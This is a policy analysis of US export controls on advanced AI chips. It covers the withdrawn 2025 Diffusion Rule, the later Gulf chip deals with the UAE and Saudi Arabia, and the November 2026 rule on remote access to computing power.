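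For most of these countries the practical loss would have been small, since most data centres hold far fewer than 50,000 advanced chips. Some Tier 2 buyers would even have gained. Companies in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia already needed a licence for any advanced chip, and the rule would have let them place small orders without one. India had more to lose, because it had the same cap as Luxembourg but about 3,000 megawatts of data-centre capacity planned.

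Harithas thought the insult mattered even for countries that the cap did not constrain in practice, because a country that was never going to lead in AI could still resent being told that it may not try.

### Cost and enforcement

The Semiconductor Industry Association doubted that BIS had the staff to run the system, especially while the federal government was cutting jobs. It also warned that a chip could count against a cap in each country where a factory worked on it, because a companion rule presumed that many unfinished chips were advanced AI chips. In its hypothetical example, chips with 0.9 million TPP of computing power used up 2.7 million TPP of caps. The association added that the limit on small orders would cover fewer chips as they became more powerful, since the TPP of some members' products had risen almost fourfold in two years.

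Glueck's main complaint was the cost of FedRAMP High, the security standard for VEUs. Thousands of commercial data centres did not meet it because they had no reason to. Glueck added that one of its controls requires a data centre to be under US jurisdiction, and that no site abroad therefore complied. BIS would have had to waive or adapt this control, because the VEU programme could not have worked if it were applied literally.

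Glueck also wrongly concluded that the rule shrank 143 countries to three and a half, a figure he reached by dividing the 25 per cent that a cloud company could place in Tier 2 by the 7 per cent limit for each country. The 7 per cent was a maximum, so a company could have spread its 25 per cent over as many of those countries as it liked. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) more carefully predicts that each company would concentrate on about three large markets and neglect the rest.

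Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass" that BIS had drafted in secret, and said it covered technology already found in gaming PCs. Anthropic and the Carnegie Endowment thought the exemption for small orders, about 1,700 H100s a year, was too generous. Carnegie wanted to start at about 300 and double the figure each year for three years, because a smuggler could set up several shell organisations and order 1,700 chips for each. BIS could not have satisfied both groups, since a lower limit would have required companies to apply for more licences and BIS to process them.

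The defenders largely accepted that enforcement was a problem. CNAS urged BIS to match any revised rule to what it could enforce, Anthropic asked for more money for the agency, and IAPS recommended technology that checks where a chip is. Carnegie pointed out that the alternatives also needed staff. The Biden administration had spent months helping to broker a single deal between Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI company, and separate negotiations with dozens of countries would take far more work.

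### Using leverage now or later

Harithas also argued that Washington was weakening its leverage by using it so widely, because each new restriction gave buyers another reason to prepare to switch. Governments that had tolerated controls on China now saw that the same controls could apply to them. Harithas expected the richer ones to reduce their dependence on both the United States and China by developing mid-range chips, perhaps with RISC-V, a chip architecture that anyone may use. These chips would be far slower than Nvidia's but good enough for much ordinary work.

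Rhodium Group saw a related contradiction in the rule, which was meant to make other countries depend on American cloud companies but also limited how much those companies could build there.

Anthropic replied that the leverage would not last in any case. It expected "powerful AI" as early as late 2026 or 2027, and thought the country that built it first would gain a decisive advantage. American chips were well ahead in 2025, so controls would achieve the most if they started at once. Harithas acknowledged that someone who expected artificial general intelligence within two or three years might reasonably accept alienating Tier 2 countries. The Carnegie paper added that Washington could also waste its leverage by dropping the controls or by selling chips for minor trade concessions, such as larger purchases of soybeans.

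### Few calls for safety conditions

Hardly anyone on either side asked BIS to make buyers test their models. Anthropic described its own tests of whether Claude could help someone make a biological weapon, but the terms it wanted for buyers concerned smuggling, remote access and military links. CNAS suggested identity checks on customers who rent enough computing power to train frontier models, in case the administration dropped the controls on model weights. IAPS wanted better protection for weights stored abroad. Even Glueck agreed that the United States should control the development abroad of frontier models that might lead to artificial general intelligence, but wanted the government to find out who controlled and used the largest data centres and then regulate only those areas of concern. Glueck did not mention testing the models.

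The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risks from AI, submitted its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) on 14 May, a day after BIS announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The response supports the rule partly as a way to reduce those risks, and discusses a coordinated pause on dangerous AI development. The specific changes it lists concern how BIS allocated computing power and which models BIS controlled.

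### The withdrawal

In February, Harithas thought the Trump administration would more likely than not keep and expand the rule, because it suited an "America First" policy. But seven Republican senators warned that the rule was too complex and might drive allies to Chinese suppliers, according to Turkel in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS justified the withdrawal by saying that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule, and a formal repeal was to follow.

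BIS issued three guidance documents the same day, one of which warned companies about using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) identifies the warning's legal basis as General Prohibition 10, which forbids dealing in goods known to be involved in an export violation. The warning was another way to keep buyers from turning to Huawei, by making Chinese chips legally risky rather than making American chips easier to get.

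A second document warned of the consequences of letting Chinese AI developers use American chips to train or run their models. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that this document relied on existing "catch-all" controls, under which a seller's obligations depend on what it knows about the buyer's plans. The third advised companies on how to detect diversion. All three dealt with who makes or uses the chips rather than whether a model is safe.

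BIS also promised a replacement rule but gave no date or details, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*. Turkel had reported that officials were considering basing licences on agreements between governments and setting the limit for small orders at 500 H100s.

Since BIS never enforced the conditions, nobody knows whether buyers would have accepted them or gone to Huawei. Buyers' behavior in the four months before the deadline is a poor guide. Anthropic reported that Chinese companies were stockpiling chips, but those companies were the rule's targets and could not have qualified as VEUs. Companies that could have qualified had good reason to wait, because the most expensive security requirements were not due until January 2026 and the new administration might scrap the rule before then. Nvidia said in January that it looked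 forward to a return to the first Trump administration's policies, and the two European commissioners said they hoped to take up their concerns with the incoming administration.

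## The terms of chip access from May 2025 to November 2026

On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, President Trump was in Abu Dhabi for the unveiling of a planned AI campus with five gigawatts of data-centre capacity. The US government then set the terms of access largely through deals with particular governments and companies, until BIS issued a general replacement for the rule in November 2026.

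### The Gulf agreements

G42 is building the Abu Dhabi campus and will run it with American partners. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says that the campus's computing power is for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) promised strict measures against diversion, and the two governments agreed to work on verifying who the customers are.

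According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the visit, the UAE also made a commercial promise to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. This supports a ten-year plan to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. The Diffusion Rule had pursued a similar aim by requiring American cloud companies with universal VEU status to keep half their computing power in the United States, whereas the UAE agreement has a foreign government help pay for American data centres.

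Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion of investment the same month, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on Trump's stop there. In November, the two countries signed a memorandum on AI and then a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. According to a White House statement quoted by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, the memorandum would give the kingdom American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* says the Saudi and Emirati partnerships are meant to put major American technology companies at the centre of both countries' AI plans.

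The first large approvals went to an American company, Microsoft. It said in November 2025 that the Commerce Department had licensed it in September to ship more than 60,000 Nvidia chips to the UAE under "stringent" safeguards (Fortune, 2025). The shipments were part of a $15.2 billion investment in the country. On 19 November the department approved sales to two Gulf companies, G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. Each may buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

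Each of those approvals exceeded the Diffusion Rule's combined cap for all unvetted buyers in a Tier 2 country, which was 790 million TPP over three years. Divided among 35,000 chips, the cap comes to about 22,600 TPP per chip, which is 1.4 times the score of an H100 but well below that of a GB300. G42 would have had to qualify as a national VEU, by meeting published conditions, to buy that many GB300s under the rule.

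The approvals were still small compared with the plans for the region. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, estimates that one gigawatt of computing requires roughly 500,000 chips. By that measure, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, or 7 per cent of the campus's first gigawatt. Unnamed sources told Reuters in May 2025 that the UAE might be allowed 500,000 chips a year, enough to add a gigawatt annually. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, which carried the Reuters report, notes that neither the White House nor the Commerce Department mentioned such a promise.

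### Unpublished conditions

G42 and Humain had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Commerce Department did not specify these requirements, but said that BIS was discussing them with the companies and would monitor compliance. Soliman urged the department to publish them so that chipmakers and data-centre operators would know what requirements to build for. AGSI had similarly found few clear public details about the earlier approvals for American companies in the UAE.

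These terms are hard to compare with the Diffusion Rule's because the licences for G42 and Humain are secret. The 19 paragraphs that a VEU had to satisfy were public, including the requirements for windows and guards. The licences may be stricter or much looser. They may even require model testing, although no official statement suggests it.

The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says that G42 is piloting a "Common Operating Picture", a monitoring system that shows American officials in real time where in the country US-made AI chips are and who is using them. The system uses cryptography to track every job on a cluster and every token (the small unit of text that a language model processes). Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, praised the system as voluntary, so G42 could presumably stop using it unless its unpublished licence terms require it to continue.

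The embassy also describes an assurance agreement from April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. Both governments were consulted on the agreement, which sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and "responsible AI". The "responsible AI" standard is the closest thing to a safety condition in the Gulf arrangements. But the agreement predates the Trump administration's deals, and the embassy mentions no test that a model must pass and no capability that would stop its release.

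Dealing with one country at a time was slow, as the Carnegie Endowment had predicted. The UAE's ambassador confirmed the first delivery of advanced Nvidia chips in May 2026, a year after the agreement. From 10 July 2026, BIS let chipmakers ship certain advanced chips without a licence to companies in the UAE that it had approved by name, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). BIS also moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a list of close partners that qualify for a major licence exception.

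BIS gave diplomatic, commercial and security reasons for upgrading the UAE's export control status, citing the country's designation as a Major Defense Partner, its help against Iran and its position as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) adds that the UAE had made commitments to protect sensitive American technology. The list of approved companies works much like a VEU list, but it applies to a single country, which had negotiated its place.

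### Export packages and Pax Silica

Two other initiatives were open to more countries. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which created the American AI Exports Program. The program invites groups of companies to propose complete packages for sale abroad: chips and servers, data systems, models, applications, and measures to keep the models secure. Each group must name its target countries, explain who will build and run the data centres, say what federal support it wants, and comply with export controls. These requirements apply to the American sellers, and foreign buyers are mainly required to buy American technology.

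Pax Silica is a State Department initiative on economic security, covering AI, computing power and critical minerals. Its declaration asks signatories to cooperate on supply chains and to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The UAE signed in January 2026, and the embassy lists Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Australia, Israel, the Netherlands and Singapore as other participants. Membership did not guarantee easy access to chips. In November 2026, BIS named Singapore as a place with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion and required a licence for chips going there.

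### A repeal that took eighteen months

The US government did not enforce the Diffusion Rule while it negotiated these deals, but the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. The official text, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, still included the conditions for VEUs in August 2026.

Some exporters may have overestimated how many licence requirements had lapsed. On 31 May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that they still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to its office or data centre in another country. Greenberg Traurig (2026) traces that requirement to November 2023, before the Diffusion Rule.

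Meanwhile, BIS was working on a broader replacement. It planned to repeal parts of the rule and write a "more streamlined framework" for exporting American AI securely. In February 2026 it sent the White House a rule for review under the new title "AI Action Plan Implementation", according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026). Press reports early that year described a draft that would have made the largest purchases depend on assurances from the buyer's government or on investment in the United States, which would have made the Gulf bargain a general policy.

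It did not take effect. Miller & Chevalier (2026) noted around midyear that BIS had still not formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. The rule that repealed it in November requires neither government assurances nor investment as a general condition of buying chips.

### The November 2026 rule

For years, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could legally rent them. BIS concluded in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule mostly keeps that interpretation and instead regulates the chips in the data centre.

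*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), 2026) requires a seller to get a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that will give "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau, China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS reviews applications case by case. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" semiconductors because a recent executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government documents.

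Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. If a data centre in Japan rented 700 H100s to a company from Shanghai, its supplier would not need a licence under this provision. At 1,000 it would. The threshold is far below what frontier training requires. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so 760 of them would need more than four years to reach the 10<sup>26</sup> operations at which the Diffusion Rule's control on weights began:

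10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (760 × 990 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds ≈ 4.2 years

The rule therefore also affects companies that only want to adapt an existing model or run one for customers.

Data centres count as one if they are linked so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This rule would probably cover a developer that trained one model across several sites. A Chinese company that rented 700 chips from each of five unconnected providers might stay under the threshold, although it could not easily combine the chips for a large training run.

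If a data centre starts renting more than the threshold to such customers after delivery, its owner or operator still needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get one or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of these earlier arrangements significant but contestable.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on a social network or products in an online shop, because it thinks they pose less of a threat. A company like ByteDance could therefore rent a large cluster to recommend videos, but would need a licence to train a chatbot on it. Because the same chips can do both jobs, the data centre's operator has to know what its customer is running as well as who owns that customer. The 2024 proposals had struggled to distinguish between uses of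 a chip. BIS does so here by commercial purpose, without testing what the model can do.

The second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and lets the Commerce Secretary add more countries. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. An American cloud company in Johor can therefore receive chips without the licence that a Malaysian company there needs. But if it rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers, the licence requirement for data centres still applies.

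BIS also threatened governments directly. If a country tolerates evasion of the rule, the United States may restrict imports from it, require licences for its chips or downgrade its status under the export rules. Individual companies could be added to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The Diffusion Rule had offered governments a larger quota in return for cooperation, but the November rule relies much more on penalties, which can apply even to a government that has not agreed to anything.

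### What remained of the Diffusion Rule

The new rule abolished the worldwide licence requirement and restored the older one for specified groups of countries. Exports to Poland and Portugal, whose place in Tier 2 had caused resentment, no longer need a licence because of their destination. BIS still claims jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are going, and it kept an exception for chip manufacturing. It dropped the export control on model weights, so a developer no longer needs a licence under that control to send the weights of its best closed model abroad.

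The validated end user (VEU) route for data centres appears to have been removed too. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, says BIS removed the "Data Center VEU framework" from the regulations. Elsewhere Gayed writes only that the cap structure disappeared, which would mean the simpler programme of October 2024 could have survived. BIS had already been cutting back the older VEU programme, and withdrew the status from three chipmakers in China at the end of 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025).

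The table sorts the main terms of this period by purpose. "None stated" means that the public description mentions no condition of that kind.

| Terms | Security | Commercial | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 assurance agreement, April 2024 | Cybersecurity, data protection, export controls | Part of a $1.5 billion partnership | "Responsible AI" standards |
| US–UAE framework, May 2025 | Customer checks, measures against diversion | Matching data centres in the United States | None stated |
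| American AI Exports Program, July 2025 | Secure models, compliance with export controls | Sale of complete American packages | None stated |
| G42 and Humain approvals, November 2025 | Unpublished security and reporting terms | None stated in the approvals | None stated |
| Pax Silica, joined by the UAE in January 2026 | Protection of sensitive technology | Cooperation on supply chains | None stated |
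| UAE rule, July 2026 | Access only for approved companies | Recognition of trade ties | None stated |
| November 2026 rule | Limits on remote access and diversion | Exclusion for American companies | None stated |

### First reactions

The November rule combined a repeal with two new licence requirements, one for data centres anywhere in the world and another for five countries. Gayed welcomed the rule as good for American cloud companies and as one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy, a description that fits the repeal but not the new requirements. Morrison Foerster sees the rule as part of a trend of controls that have grown, unevenly, since 2022. The firm advised companies to comment on the 12 million TPP threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

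Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticises BIS for calling five countries diversion risks without giving the evidence for each. It also asks why new licences would work better than enforcing the existing ones. The timing drew attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for possible export violations, though the rule does not name it. According to PolicyRisk, BIS added seven companies from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List a few days after the rule took effect.

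The government also made the rule in an unusual way. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it without first inviting comments. Agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

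### Could safety conditions return?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes easier exports for chipmakers that build verification into their chips, whereas the 2024 proposals put most of the burden on the buyer and its government. Chipmakers have resisted making this technology compulsory. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposed a bill that would require security mechanisms in exported chips, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warning that they could undermine foreign trust in American chips.

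A reward might meet less resistance than a mandate, but it is worth less when more markets are open without it. Under the Diffusion Rule, exports to every country needed a licence or an exception, so easier treatment for a qualifying chip would have been worth a lot to Nvidia. The November rule allows sales to most countries without a licence. The reward would now matter mainly for sales to places that still need one, such as Malaysia or China, where American officials worry more about who gets the chips than about whether the buyer tests its models.

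Verification has also progressed furthest on the question of who is using the chips. If G42's monitoring system works as described, it can show which customers are using a cluster and what jobs they are running. In principle, it could also support a safety condition. An outside laboratory could test a model and record a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights, which changes if anyone alters them. The data centre could then prove that it was running the version that had passed. But someone would still have to decide which tests a model must pass, and the fingerprint would not help detect a dangerous ability that the laboratory had missed.
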